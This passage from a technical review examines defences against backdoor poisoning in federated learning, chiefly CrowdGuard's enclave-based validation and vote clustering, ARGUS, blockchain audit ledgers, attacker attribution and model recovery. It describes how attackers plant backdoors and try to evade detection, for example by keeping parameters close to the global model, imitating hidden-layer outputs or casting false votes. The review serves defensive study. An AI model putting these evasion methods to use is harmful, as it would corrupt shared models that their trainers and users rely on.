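5. Each client's enclave tests the models and returns a vote on each. It reports its own client's model as clean without testing it.
6. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the models judged poisoned and averages the rest. Every remaining model counts equally, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

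Attestation prevents a malicious client from changing how its enclave reaches a verdict, but it does not check the data the client supplies. The client can load false images or labels that lead the genuine program to a wrong verdict. The hardware keeps the models confidential, but the server still has to deal with false votes from malicious validators.

### How a validator finds a poisoned model

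**Layer outputs.** The enclave runs every image in the client's dataset through the current global model and each submitted model, and records every layer's output. If it skipped some layers, the attacker could hide the backdoor in them.

**Distances to the global model.** For each image and layer, the enclave measures the Euclidean and cosine distances between a submitted model's output and the global model's. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, while cosine distance depends only on their direction. If the global model produces (3, 4) and a submitted model produces (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 but the cosine distance is 0, because both point the same way. Using both distances makes it harder to hide a change by keeping either the direction or the size of the output close to normal.

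**Ratio to the validator's own model.** The raw distances do not yet separate honest from poisoned models, so the enclave divides each one by the distance for the validator's own model, which the validator assumes to be clean. It then subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign. For model $m$, image $s$ and layer $l$, with $d_l(m,s)$ as the distance to the global model and $R$ as the validator's own model,

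$$r_l(m,s) = \frac{d_l(m,s)}{d_l(R,s)}, \qquad z_l(m,s) = \operatorname{sign}(r_l(m,s)-1)\,(r_l(m,s)-1)^2.$$

Suppose the validator's own model is 0.20 from the global model at some layer, two other honest models are 0.22 and 0.18 away, and a poisoned one is 0.30 away. The ratios are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.5, and the final values are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.25. The poisoned model is only about a third further away than the more distant honest one, but its value is 25 times as large. Dividing by the validator's own distance also puts all layers on a common scale, so layers that change a lot even in honest training do not outweigh the others.

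The enclave averages these values over the images in each class, because images of one class take a similar path through the network. Rieger and colleagues call the resulting table the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric. It has a row for each model and a column for each combination of class and layer.

**Principal component analysis** is a standard method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. It reduces each model to a single score. In the experiments, this score captured over 65 per cent of the variation between models, and usually over 80 per cent.

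The enclave looks for poisoned models by comparing how the scores spread above and below the median. If all models are honest, the two sides should look much the same. If a minority is poisoned, the median should still belong to an honest model, and the poisoned models will stretch one side. For example, if the honest scores lie within 1 of the median on either side and four poisoned models score 6 above it, the upper distances from the median have a larger mean and a wider spread than the lower ones. The enclave uses three statistical tests to compare the means, variances and overall shapes of the two sides. It also looks for single outliers, first with a boxplot rule and then by checking for scores more than three standard deviations from the mean.

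**Iterative pruning.** If any of these checks raises an alarm, the enclave sorts the scores into two clusters and removes the models in the smaller one. It then repeats the checks on the remaining models until none raises an alarm. Repeating them helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because the most conspicuous group can mask the others. The enclave stops early if it has removed about half the models, which prevents some false alarms but could leave a poisoned model in place.

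The enclave goes through this procedure once with cosine and once with Euclidean distances, and votes against any model that either analysis removes.

Rieger and colleagues set the significance level of the three tests at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. A lower level makes the tests raise fewer alarms and miss more attacks, contrary to their claim that it would lead to more rejections of honest models. The outlier checks are more likely than the tests to cause false alarms. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, the usual boxplot rule would flag at least one of 20 scores in more than a tenth of rounds. Even an honest validator can therefore reach the wrong verdict.

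### Combining votes that may be false

Counting the votes on each model separately can easily fail when nearly half the voters are dishonest. Suppose 49 of 100 clients submit poisoned models and vote to accept everything. If all 51 honest clients vote to reject a poisoned model, they have only a bare majority. If one of them misses it, the vote is 50 to 50, and the model enters the average because no majority rejected it.

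CrowdGuard compares the clients' complete sets of votes instead. In this example, 50 honest clients reject the same 49 models, one rejects 48 of them, and the 49 attackers reject none. The server's enclave divides the voters into two clusters. The mistaken client differs from the other honest clients on one model and from the attackers on 48, so it is grouped with the honest clients. The enclave discards the smaller cluster, which contains the 49 attackers. It then adopts the most common set of votes in the larger cluster, which is the set shared by the 50 correct clients. This excludes all 49 poisoned models, including the one that a simple count would have accepted.

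Rieger and colleagues compared voting rules in their standard setting of 20 clients, nine of them malicious. When the attackers voted to accept every model and one or two honest clients each missed a poisoned one, a simple majority let through one or two of the nine poisoned models. Each clustering step alone accepted all nine in at least one scenario. Only the two steps together removed every poisoned model in all five scenarios.

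This advantage depends on attackers voting very differently from honest clients. If the 49 attackers voted honestly on most models and protected only one, the two groups' votes would differ mainly on that model. Two honest mistakes on it would give the attackers' side 51 votes to 49, and clustering would help no more than counting. Rieger and colleagues expect the second step to handle attackers who imitate honest votes, but their comparison did not include this case. The attack may be hard to carry out, because the attackers would have to find false data that lead the genuine program to exactly the verdict they want.

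### What CrowdGuard assumes

The defence needs an honest majority in every round, both to find the honest median and to identify the honest cluster of votes. If the server draws participants at random, some rounds may lack that majority even when most enrolled clients are honest. With 30 per cent malicious clients in a large pool, a draw of 20 would include ten or more malicious clients in about 5 per cent of rounds, rising to about 41 per cent of rounds if 45 per cent of the pool were malicious.

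The problem disappears if everybody takes part every time. This is feasible in the cross-silo setting that Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind, where a few well-equipped institutions, such as hospitals, train a model together. These institutions are also more likely than phone users to have suitable hardware. If some clients lack it, the server can use only part of the group as validators, but then it must assume a smaller share of attackers. Rieger and colleagues state in their conference slides that Intel's federated-learning framework OpenFL has integrated CrowdGuard.

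CrowdGuard also depends on the hardware being secure. Its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from traces such as its use of shared memory caches. Rieger and colleagues note that known attacks extract less than 100 bytes per second, which is negligible next to the size of a model. At that rate, copying a 10 MB model would take more than a day, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take less than a second. An attacker with the right key could read models in transit or impersonate an enclave. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on other researchers' countermeasures to prevent such attacks.

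A successful attack of this kind would expose the models, but a poisoned model would still need enough false votes to pass.

### Perfect scores, with some reservations

In the standard experiment, 20 clients hold 2,560 CIFAR-10 images each, all from a single class. Nine malicious clients plant a semantic backdoor using constrain-and-scale, the attack that had defeated BaFFLe. Rieger and colleagues then varied one condition at a time.

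| Condition | Settings tested |
|---|---|
| Data distribution, CIFAR-10 | From evenly mixed classes to one or two classes per client, plus Dirichlet and normal distributions |
| Data distribution, MNIST (handwritten digits) | Evenly mixed classes, and one or two classes per client |
| Share of poisoned models | 5–45% of 20 clients, up to 49% of 100, up to 40% of 10 |
| Type of backdoor | Pixel pattern, semantic, relabelling of a whole class, two backdoors at once |
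| Poisoned share of attackers' data | 10–90% |
| Balance between attack and concealment ($\alpha$) | 0.1–0.9 |

CrowdGuard removed every poisoned model and no honest one in all these settings. The hardest data split had ten clients, four of them malicious, each holding a different class. In a test without attackers, CrowdGuard also kept all the models when 40 per cent of the clients shared a main class.

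The one exception was the first round, when the model still had random parameters. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted all models in that round, but the results table gives a false-positive rate of 100 per cent and no missed attacks, which would mean it rejected all of them. Backdoor accuracy stayed at 0 per cent, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

Rieger and colleagues tried two ways of adapting attacks to the defence. In one, attackers kept their model's parameters close to the global model's. In the other, they first trained an honest model and then trained the poisoned one to imitate its hidden-layer outputs. The first, simpler method was harder to detect, so the researchers used it throughout. They say imitation failed because the attacker doesn't know other clients' data. BaFFLe also relies on the attacker not knowing this data, but CrowdGuard gives the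 attacker many more values to match.

The results cover more than 60 settings, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. However, the settings are less varied than they might seem, because the attackers' own models always reached 100 per cent backdoor accuracy before averaging. A backdoor that strong is easier for a validator to detect. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who hides the backdoor much better can no longer plant it, because averaging dilutes it. That is plausible for a single round, but it is unclear whether many malicious clients could build up a weak backdoor over a long period.

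Tests of related defences also give some reason for caution. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) re-tested defences in systems that detect network intrusions. These defences score clients by comparing their behaviour with a trusted reference. When the trigger was strong, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, and no defence lowered that rate. RepGuard held it to 10 per cent, but only when the trigger was weak. The study did not test CrowdGuard, and the defences it examined use a small trusted dataset at the server, whereas CrowdGuard uses many clients' data. Still, the results show that comparing internal representations does not reliably expose a backdoor in every kind of data.

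Rieger and colleagues also compared CrowdGuard with six other defences in the standard setting, for one round.

| Defence | Who or what it relies on | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without an attack | – | 0% | 62.0% |
| None, under attack | – | 80% | 61.5% |
| Differential privacy | Added noise | 80% | 50.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Clients' accuracy tests | 100% | 61.2% |
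| Median | Server | 0% | 10.0% |
| FoolsGold | Server | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | Server | 100% | 63.8% |
| Auror | Server | 80% | 68.4% |
| CrowdGuard | Clients' hidden-layer tests | 0% | 62.0% |

Zhao and colleagues' scheme also sends individual models to clients but has them test only the models' accuracy, and it failed completely against an attack designed to leave accuracy intact. The median and FoolsGold stopped the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

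These comparisons favour CrowdGuard, since giving each client a single class is about the hardest case for methods that rely on honest updates resembling each other. Auror removed no models, so its accuracy should have matched the undefended system's 61.5 per cent, but the table lists it as 68.4 per cent. Differences of a few percentage points may therefore have nothing to do with the defences.

### What it costs in time and traffic

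Validating 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave. Running the models on the client's images took 19.7 seconds, calculating the inspection metric 5.5, transmission 4.0 and attestation 0.1. Without the enclave, the same work took 12.8 seconds with a graphics card and 18.1 on the processor, so protecting the models added 11.4 seconds on the same processor. This is a modest addition for institutions that spend much longer on training.

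The traffic is a bigger obstacle. If each of 20 clients receives all 20 models, the server sends 400 models per round. At 10 MB each, roughly the size Andreina and colleagues gave for their image classifier, this comes to 200 MB per client and 4 GB in total. Ordinary training needs 20 downloads of the global model and 20 uploads, or 400 MB. CrowdGuard adds its 4 GB to that, which makes eleven times the normal traffic. Each client could supply its own model to its enclave directly, but that would save only 20 transfers.

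Unlike in BaFFLe, clients cannot reuse earlier downloads, because all the models are new every round. The traffic also grows with the square of the number of participants. With 100 clients, the server would send 10,000 models, or 100 GB, and each client would need about two and a half minutes to validate its 100 models if validation time grows in proportion to their number. Rieger and colleagues ran their experiments on a single server, so the 4 seconds for transmission does not show how long it would take on a real network. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, 200 MB takes at least 16 seconds.

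Memory may also be a constraint. The layer outputs come to 94,218 numbers per image, or about 1 GB for 2,560 images if the enclave holds them all at once. The test machine reserved 128 GB of protected memory, but older or smaller devices may have much less. An enclave can use less memory by testing one model at a time and keeping only the distances.

### Neighbours who check without enclaves

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant trains a model, sends it to a few neighbours and averages what it receives from them. Neighbours already see one another's models, so there is no reason to put the inspection in an enclave. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, use this arrangement for a defence called ARGUS. They wrongly describe CrowdGuard as sending clients the aggregated model, but they are right that it needs a central point of aggregation.

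ARGUS looks for the trigger itself. When a node receives a model, the node searches for a small pattern that it can add to its own images to make the model put them in a chosen class, and it repeats this search for every class. If the best pattern works on more than half of a few test images, the node suspects a backdoor.

On its own, this test raises far too many false alarms. A neighbour with mostly cat images will send a model biased towards predicting "cat", and a node can easily find a pattern that makes the model classify other images as cats. Biswas and colleagues observed that these accidental patterns depend on the data of the node that finds them, so two nodes examining the same benign model usually find different ones. A planted trigger is part of the model itself, so different nodes tend to find patterns close to it.

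The node therefore asks the suspect's other neighbours for the patterns they found. It compares these with its own pattern using the structural similarity index, a standard measure for comparing images, and rejects the model if enough of them are similar. To set the threshold, Biswas and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random patterns and chose a value that only 1 per cent of the pairs exceeded. For CIFAR-10 this was 0.42, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

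Two confirmed rejections in a row make a neighbour a suspect, and a third within the next three rounds excludes it permanently. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, nodes rejected 80 per cent of malicious models and 1.1 per cent of honest ones. If rounds were independent, an attacker would have about a 63 per cent chance of exclusion within its first five rounds, since 0.8² × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 0.63. By the same calculation, an honest neighbour's chance would be about four in a million.

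The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each, two of them malicious. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by backdoor accuracy, averaged over three runs. Each node applied Multi-Krum, a filtering rule from the server-based setting, to its neighbours' models. The last column shows an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities in advance.

| Dataset | No defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Attackers known |
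|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 35.3% / 78.0% | 41.5% / 17.8% | 45.6% / 6.9% | 48.4% / 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven data | 43.2% / 72.4% | 47.4% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 1.7% | 54.7% / 0.1% |
| FEMNIST | 69.4% / 99.8% | 73.2% / 0% | 72.8% / 0% | 73.5% / 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 28.3% / 46.9% | 37.3% / 0% | 43.3% / 0% | 48.2% / 0% |

Most of the improvement came from consulting neighbours. When the data was very uneven, nodes that relied only on their own test rejected 82 per cent of all models and lost 13 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ideal defence. Nodes that also used confirmation from neighbours rejected 14 per cent.

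The protection depends on where the attackers are in the network. In a fully connected network of eight nodes, four of them malicious, backdoor accuracy reached 26 per cent. Each honest node needed three confirmations, so all three other honest nodes had to find a similar pattern, and they caught only 16.4 per cent of malicious models. In a ring of 16 nodes with two adjacent attackers, each attacker had only one honest neighbour, which had no other honest node to consult. Backdoor accuracy reached 48.5 per cent at those two neighbours and averaged 5.7 per cent at the other honest nodes. An honest majority across the whole network is therefore not enough, because the defence works only if each attacker has several honest neighbours.

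ARGUS adds almost no traffic because the patterns are tiny compared with the models. On CIFAR-10, the data sent per round rose from 59.25 to 59.32 MB. But the search for triggers makes training much slower. A round took 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST and nine times as long on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes to search.

These results show that participants can inspect individual models effectively without enclaves, but doing so exposes the models to other participants, which CrowdGuard's enclaves prevent. A node with three neighbours reveals its model only to them in each round, whereas CrowdGuard without enclaves would reveal each client's model to the server and all 19 other clients. None of the experiments measured what a curious neighbour could infer from the models it receives.

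ARGUS makes it harder than a bare vote does to frame an honest node, because a liar has to produce a pattern similar to one it has not seen. Voting "poisoned" without such a pattern achieves nothing. Shielding an attacker is easier, because a liar only has to report that it found nothing. But CrowdGuard could not just adopt the same test, because ARGUS searches for small patterns added to an image. Biswas and colleagues state that semantic backdoors, the kind in CrowdGuard's standard experiment, are outside its scope.

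## A ledger that records updates for later audit (Preuveneers and colleagues)

BaFFLe and CrowdGuard are designed to stop a backdoor before it enters the model, and neither leaves much to investigate if one gets through. The system in *Chained Anomaly Detection Models for Federated Learning* (Preuveneers, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) instead writes every client's update and every averaged model to a permissioned blockchain, so that someone can later trace a fault to its source. It does not assess the quality of the updates.

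### A detector for network traffic, not for updates

The anomaly detection models in the paper's title detect intrusions in network traffic, which is the task the clients are training for. They do not inspect updates. Preuveneers and colleagues measured how much a ledger slows training down. They ran no poisoning attack, so there is no detection rate or backdoor accuracy to compare with those of BaFFLe and CrowdGuard.

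The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. It takes fifty numbers describing a network connection, passes them through layers of 25, 10 and 25 neurons, and outputs fifty numbers. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reproduces normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large difference between input and output suggests an attack. A malicious client could plant a backdoor by adding the attacker's traffic to its training data, so that the model treats that traffic as normal.

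Preuveneers and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a public collection of traffic from 12 machines over five days, and trained only on the Monday, which contains no attacks. With all the data on one computer, the model was about 97 per cent accurate, but only on normal traffic, so the figure does not show how many intrusions it would catch. They then divided the work among up to 12 desktop computers on a fast wired network, which makes their timings more realistic than those of a simulation on one machine.

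### One update from publication to confirmation

The ledger runs on MultiChain, an open-source platform for private blockchains. Preuveneers and colleagues ruled out public chains such as Bitcoin because they create blocks too slowly for so many updates. In MultiChain, the permitted nodes take turns creating blocks. An update from the second computer, host02, travels as follows.

1. The administrator, working on host01, creates the chain and a stream, which is a named series of entries on the ledger. The administrator publishes the initial model there and gives the other nodes permission to connect, write and create blocks.
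2. host02 trains the model on its own traffic and publishes the resulting changes to the weights under the key "host02_1". (Weights are the parameters on the connections between neurons.)
3. The node whose turn it is puts the entry into a block, and the other nodes check the block and add it to their copies of the ledger.
4. Each further block adds one confirmation to the entry.
5. host01 looks up the key and retrieves the update.

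Preuveneers and colleagues print one such entry, which lists the publisher's address, the weight changes (0.1, −0.23 and so on), a transaction number, a block time equivalent to 13:31:48 UTC on 1 November 2018, and 52 confirmations. The count includes the block that holds the entry, so anyone changing the −0.23 would have to replace 52 blocks and get the other nodes to accept the new version.

### Averaging at once or waiting for the ledger

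The parameter server, as the paper calls the computer that averages the updates, can work in two modes.

In the immediate mode, clients send their updates to the server and publish them on the ledger. The server averages the updates without waiting for confirmation. If an update is still unconfirmed after four blocks, the server goes back to an earlier model stored on the ledger and discards the unconfirmed updates. The blockchain added 5 to 15 per cent to the computing time in this mode.

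In the waiting mode, the server uses only updates that the ledger has confirmed. Although the server waited for just one confirmation, producing a new model took up to 41 seconds with a block every 15 seconds, MultiChain's default, and 13 seconds with a block every 5 seconds. Both times are slightly under three block intervals, which suggests that most of the delay came from waiting for blocks. If the same ratio held at 2 seconds, the shortest interval that Preuveneers and colleagues mention, a new model would take five to six seconds.

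Preuveneers and colleagues chose the immediate mode for their prototype and recommend waiting when new data arrive infrequently. The rollback after four blocks responds only to a missing confirmation, so a poisoned update that reaches the ledger in time stays in the model in either mode.

The immediate mode also has a gap, because a client delivers its update twice and could send the server a poisoned version while recording a clean one on the ledger. Preuveneers and colleagues do not describe comparing the two. An auditor who recalculated the average from the ledger would see that it did not match the published model, but could not tell from the ledger whether the client or the server had cheated. The waiting mode closes this gap because the server takes its updates from the ledger.

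### What the record proves

A ledger entry shows which account published an update, what the update contained and when it entered a block. If most nodes are honest, it also shows that nobody has altered the update since.

The entries also let an auditor check the server. Suppose 12 clients with equal amounts of data publish changes to one weight that add up to 0.60. The weight must then change by 0.05 in the new model. If the published change is 0.07, the server averaged the changes incorrectly, by accident or on purpose. If the clients had unequal amounts of data, the auditor would need the size of each client's dataset, which the entry printed in the paper does not include and which a client could exaggerate. In the experiments, all clients had the same amount of data.

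None of this shows that an update came from honest training. Preuveneers and colleagues acknowledge that the blockchain "cannot assure the veracity of the data". If host02 trained on traffic that included a planted attack, its −0.23 would have the same valid signature and confirmations as an honest value. An auditor could check the value by repeating the training, but would need host02's private traffic. Preuveneers and colleagues also consider the calculation too heavy for a smart contract, and MultiChain could not run smart contracts anyway. They leave the search for poisoned updates to separate monitoring, possibly long after the event. Later systems instead have nodes score updates before recording them.

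The ledger can correctly show which client submitted a poisoned update, but that client may not be the source of the attack. In one of the attacks Preuveneers and colleagues consider, an intruder takes over a monitored machine and feeds false traffic to the client that collects its data. The client trains as instructed and signs a poisoned update. An investigator who traces the update to the client still has to find the compromised machine.

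A conventional server could provide part of this evidence by archiving clients' signed updates. The signatures would prove what each client sent, but the server could delete an update or deny receiving it. The ledger therefore helps most when the server itself is under suspicion. Preuveneers and colleagues include a compromised server among their attacks and call the server the most security-sensitive component.

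### Who can read the ledger and who grants access

If all clients can read each other's updates, a malicious client can study them and shape its own to look normal. Preuveneers and colleagues therefore use two streams, one for updates and one for averaged models. Clients may write only to the update stream and read only from the model stream.

This makes open auditing harder. A client needs the individual updates to verify the server's averaging, and the two-stream rule hides them. The same paper presents verification by every connected client with read permission as an advantage, but under this rule only someone with access to both streams can carry out the audit, and the clients have to trust that auditor's report.

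It is also unclear how well the rule protects the updates. Preuveneers and colleagues state that each node has a full copy of the ledger, and they do not describe encrypting the entries, so an attacker with full control of a node might be able to read the update stream from its disk. Even without that access, a client can multiply the published average by 12 and subtract its own update to get the sum of the other eleven. That sum reveals less than the individual updates would, but it shows an attacker the direction of the honest clients' combined update.

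The administrator is another weak point. One administrator granted all the permissions in the experiments, and Preuveneers and colleagues assume that this person would not admit colluding attackers. MultiChain tolerates a misbehaving minority of nodes, but a dishonest administrator could admit enough colluding nodes to form a majority. Participants therefore have to trust the administrator to admit honest nodes instead of trusting the server to keep an honest record. Secretly changing old entries would still be harder for the administrator than for a single server, because the other nodes have copies.

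### Storing ten million weights

The autoencoder has only 3,000 weights, so an update takes 12 KB at four bytes per weight. An update for an image classifier with ten million weights would take 40 MB. The table compares the two over 50 rounds with 12 clients, assuming the ledger stores all 12 updates and the averaged model each round.

| Stored on the ledger | 3,000 weights | 10 million weights |
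|---|---|---|
| One update | 12 KB | 40 MB |
| One round (13 entries) | 156 KB | 520 MB |
| 50 rounds | 7.8 MB | 26 GB |
| 50 rounds, copies on 12 nodes | 94 MB | 312 GB |

These are minimum figures, because MultiChain's printed entry gives the weights as text, which takes more than four bytes each, and blockchains add overhead. *LiteChain* (2025), which compares storage schemes on another permissioned platform, describes a 26.3 MB file that took up 147 MB after the system split it across several blocks and added signatures. At that rate, the 26 GB in the table would become about 146 GB on every node.

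The measured overhead of 5 to 15 per cent therefore applies to very small updates. Preuveneers and colleagues acknowledge that the number of weights determines the impact, but they expect the relative overhead to remain limited for larger models, which they did not test. They reason that such models usually work on raw data, which federated learning avoids sending to a central computer. On a 100 Mbit/s connection, a node would need at least 42 seconds just to receive the 520 MB from one round.

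Averaging less often would shrink the ledger. If clients went through their data five times between averages, the same amount of training would take ten rounds instead of 50, and the ledger would need a fifth of the space. But each entry would then combine five passes of training, giving an auditor less detail. Preuveneers and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faster local training and more frequent audit records.

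### Hashes on the ledger, models elsewhere

Most later systems keep the models off the chain and record only their hashes, because the models are too large to fit in a transaction. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier whose 25 million parameters take up about 100 MB. Public blockchains generally limit a transaction to a few hundred kilobytes. *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (2026) describes off-chain storage with references on the chain as the dominant pattern.

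A hash lets an auditor confirm that a stored update is the one the client originally committed to. If a system hashes each layer separately and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains (a Merkle tree), the auditor can check a single layer without downloading the rest of the model. Hashes also take up far less space on the chain than whole models. In *LiteChain*'s comparison with 50 devices, storing whole models took 14.4 GB over 100 rounds, while storing hashes took 9.4 MB. The whole-model figure hardly grows with the number of devices, so it appears to cover only one model per round, and storing every device's update would take far more.

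Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, measured the difference with 200 clients training on handwritten digits for 12 rounds. The clients' updates and the global models took up 144.9 MiB off the chain, while their identifiers took up 0.163 MiB. The model was again small, at about 61 KiB per file. With larger models, the identifiers would be even smaller relative to the files, since a hash has the same length whatever the file size. The remaining overhead comes from the number of transactions, which was 5,026 in this run. Reserving places and publishing identifiers for individual clients accounted for 87 per cent of the computing charges on the chain. Balla and Lalis used a local test chain, so they did not measure the delays of a public network.

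Their system also specifies how to audit a round. The auditor starts with the rules on the ledger, the identifier of the previous model and the list of published updates. The auditor then fetches each included update, checks its hash and format, reruns the agreed averaging and compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash. If the data used to score the updates are public, the auditor can also recalculate the scores. Balla and Lalis describe this audit as weaker than a cryptographic proof of correct averaging, but stronger than trusting a silent coordinator. They also state that malicious updates can still affect the model.

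A hash is of little use without the update file it refers to, because nobody can reconstruct the update from a 32-byte hash. Several recent designs do not keep these files for long, which limits what an audit can cover.

- *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) advertises "full auditability" from one 32-byte hash per update, but automatically deletes the updates from old rounds after a period that the operator can set.
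- *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) reports a simulated ledger of under 12 KB after 15 rounds and 83.7 MB of other storage per node, which holds only the latest global model.
- *LiteChain* clears out old data every 20 rounds, which helps it to need only 0.58 MB for 100 rounds.
- *AuditFL* assumes reliable storage, but only for the period around each round.

These choices are reasonable for verifying updates during training, but they do not suit an investigation into a backdoor discovered a year later. By then, the auditor may be able to prove that client 7 submitted something in round 12, but not what it submitted. Preuveneers and colleagues' resource-intensive method avoids this problem because it stores the updates themselves on the ledger.

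### After a backdoor comes to light

Suppose a company finds that its intrusion detector ignores one particular attack. It wants to identify the participant who trained the model to ignore it, repair the model, and exclude that participant from future training.

**Attribution.** The ledger lists every client's updates but does not show which of them caused the fault. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose a way to find out, starting from one misclassified input. For an input $x$ that the model wrongly gives the label $y$, they calculate an influence score for each client $i$:

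$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}.$$

$w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when the model confidently gives $x$ the label $y$. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ measures how the loss changes with each parameter. The sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part. A high score means the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

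For example, if a model has one parameter and a learning rate of 1, and the gradient in some round is −2, an update of +0.5 adds 1.0 to its sender's score and an update of −0.1 subtracts 0.2.

An honest client can also get a high score. If the backdoor makes the model label certain cars as birds, a client with many bird photographs will also push the model towards predicting "bird". Jia and colleagues therefore calculate another score with a random input in place of $x$. The honest client tends to score high on both, while the attacker scores high mainly on the misclassified car. A clustering algorithm then separates the groups. Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to the method.

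They assume an honest server that stores the global models and individual updates from selected rounds. Preuveneers and colleagues' ledger contains the same material and would make it harder for a dishonest server to tamper with it. Neither group tried combining the method with the ledger, and the score would need adapting to an autoencoder, which does not assign labels. The method also needs individual updates, so it does not work if secure aggregation hides them.

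If the attacker first contributed in round 20 of 50, the company can roll back to the averaged model from round 19 and repeat the last 31 rounds without the attacker. This would take about 35 minutes at the pace of Preuveneers and colleagues' single-computer run, which took 57 minutes for 50 rounds. For a large model, repeating the rounds could be prohibitively expensive. Rolling back also requires the system to have kept the old model, not only the latest one.

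Subtracting the attacker's past updates from the current model takes less work, but later training depends on earlier updates. In the ten-client example from the beginning, the attacker's +1.00 contributed 0.10 to the average and helped move the parameter from 2.00 to 2.118. Suppose that in the next round ten honest clients each send −0.098, which brings it back to 2.02. Subtracting the attacker's 0.10 would then give 1.92 and damage a model that had already recovered. *FedTrident* (2026) subtracts past updates with a correction, and notes that the accumulated corrections are smaller if removal happens early. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) argues that treating recovery as a numerical rollback often leaves some malicious influence behind, and that storing the complete history is impractical.

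Some recovery methods need much less history. *FedUP* (2025) uses only the model weights from the last training round, and its threat model allows just under half of the clients to be malicious. If such methods prove reliable, repairing the model will not require old updates, and the main reason to keep them will be to identify the attacker.

In a permissioned system, the administrator can exclude a client by withdrawing its right to write to the ledger. This works because each account belongs to a known organisation. In an open system, the attacker could return under another name, so some designs add a financial penalty. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) requires each client to pay a deposit through a smart contract on a public chain. That chain also stores hashes of the updates, while a private chain stores the updates themselves. If the participants later discover a backdoor,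 a detection algorithm looks for the clients responsible and the contract fines them. Desai and colleagues report that this worked in their experiments, but they designed the algorithm for pixel-pattern backdoors, and it might not find the source of a semantic one.

The company should exclude the attackers before it repairs the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which malicious clients send crafted updates during the recovery, so that the supposedly clean model remains poisoned. If the investigation misses some of the attackers, they can therefore poison the repaired model too.

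## Committees and stakeholders judge updates before they count

Preuveneers and colleagues' ledger stores both honest and poisoned updates, to be judged later. In the designs below, nodes judge first, and their verdict decides what enters the chain or the next model. An elected committee may score each update, randomly assigned validators may vote on it, or clients may stake tokens and vote on the aggregated model. All of these designs judge a model by its accuracy on the validator's own data.

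### A committee scores each update

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the central server with a permissioned blockchain and a committee of clients.

1. Active nodes outside the committee download the latest model from the chain, train it on their own data and send their updates to the committee.
2. Each committee member tests every updated model on its own data.
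3. The median of the members' accuracy figures becomes the update's score.
4. The committee writes each qualified update to the chain, together with the sender's address and the score.
5. Once the chain holds a set number of updates, the committee averages them and writes the new model to the next block.
6. The senders of accepted updates become candidates for the next committee.

If $G$ is the current model, $U_i$ the update of client $i$ and $D_j$ the data of committee member $j$, the score is

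$$s_i = \operatorname{median}_{j}\ \text{acc}(G + U_i;\, D_j).$$

Li and colleagues leave open how high a score must be to qualify.

The median limits what a lying member can do. Suppose one member of a five-person committee wants to promote an accomplice's noisy update and suppress an honest one.

| Update | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 (dishonest) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
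| Honest | 84% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 10% | 81% | 67.2% |
| Noisy | 12% | 15% | 10% | 14% | 97% | 14% | 29.6% |

The false scores distort the mean considerably but hardly affect the median. If two members inflated the noisy update's score, the median would rise only to the highest honest score. With three dishonest members, the median would be one of their scores, so they could give any update any score.

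Such lies are hard to trace from the record. Li and colleagues list the combined score among an update block's contents, but not the five individual scores, so an auditor could see that a bad update had scored 97 per cent but not which members had rated it highly.

Committee members do not train during their term, so their data serve as a validation set, which changes with each new committee. Li and colleagues compare this to k-fold cross-validation, in which each part of a dataset is used in turn as the test set. The comparison is loose because a member's data may already have been used to train the model in earlier rounds.

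A committee also reduces the number of tests needed. In the attack experiment, 90 nodes were active at a time, 18 of them on the committee. Testing the other 72 nodes' updates on the committee's 18 datasets takes 1,296 tests. By Li and colleagues' formula, it would take 8,100 if every node checked every other.

The experiments used FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset from the BaFFLe tests, with data spread unevenly across 900 simulated devices. Without an attack, the system was 89.3 to 90.0 per cent accurate, 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below ordinary federated learning. In the attack, malicious nodes added random Gaussian noise to their updates, and malicious committee members scored those updates at 90 to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues plot the results for different shares of malicious nodes and conclude that the committee withstood much higher shares than plain averaging or taking the median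 of the updates.

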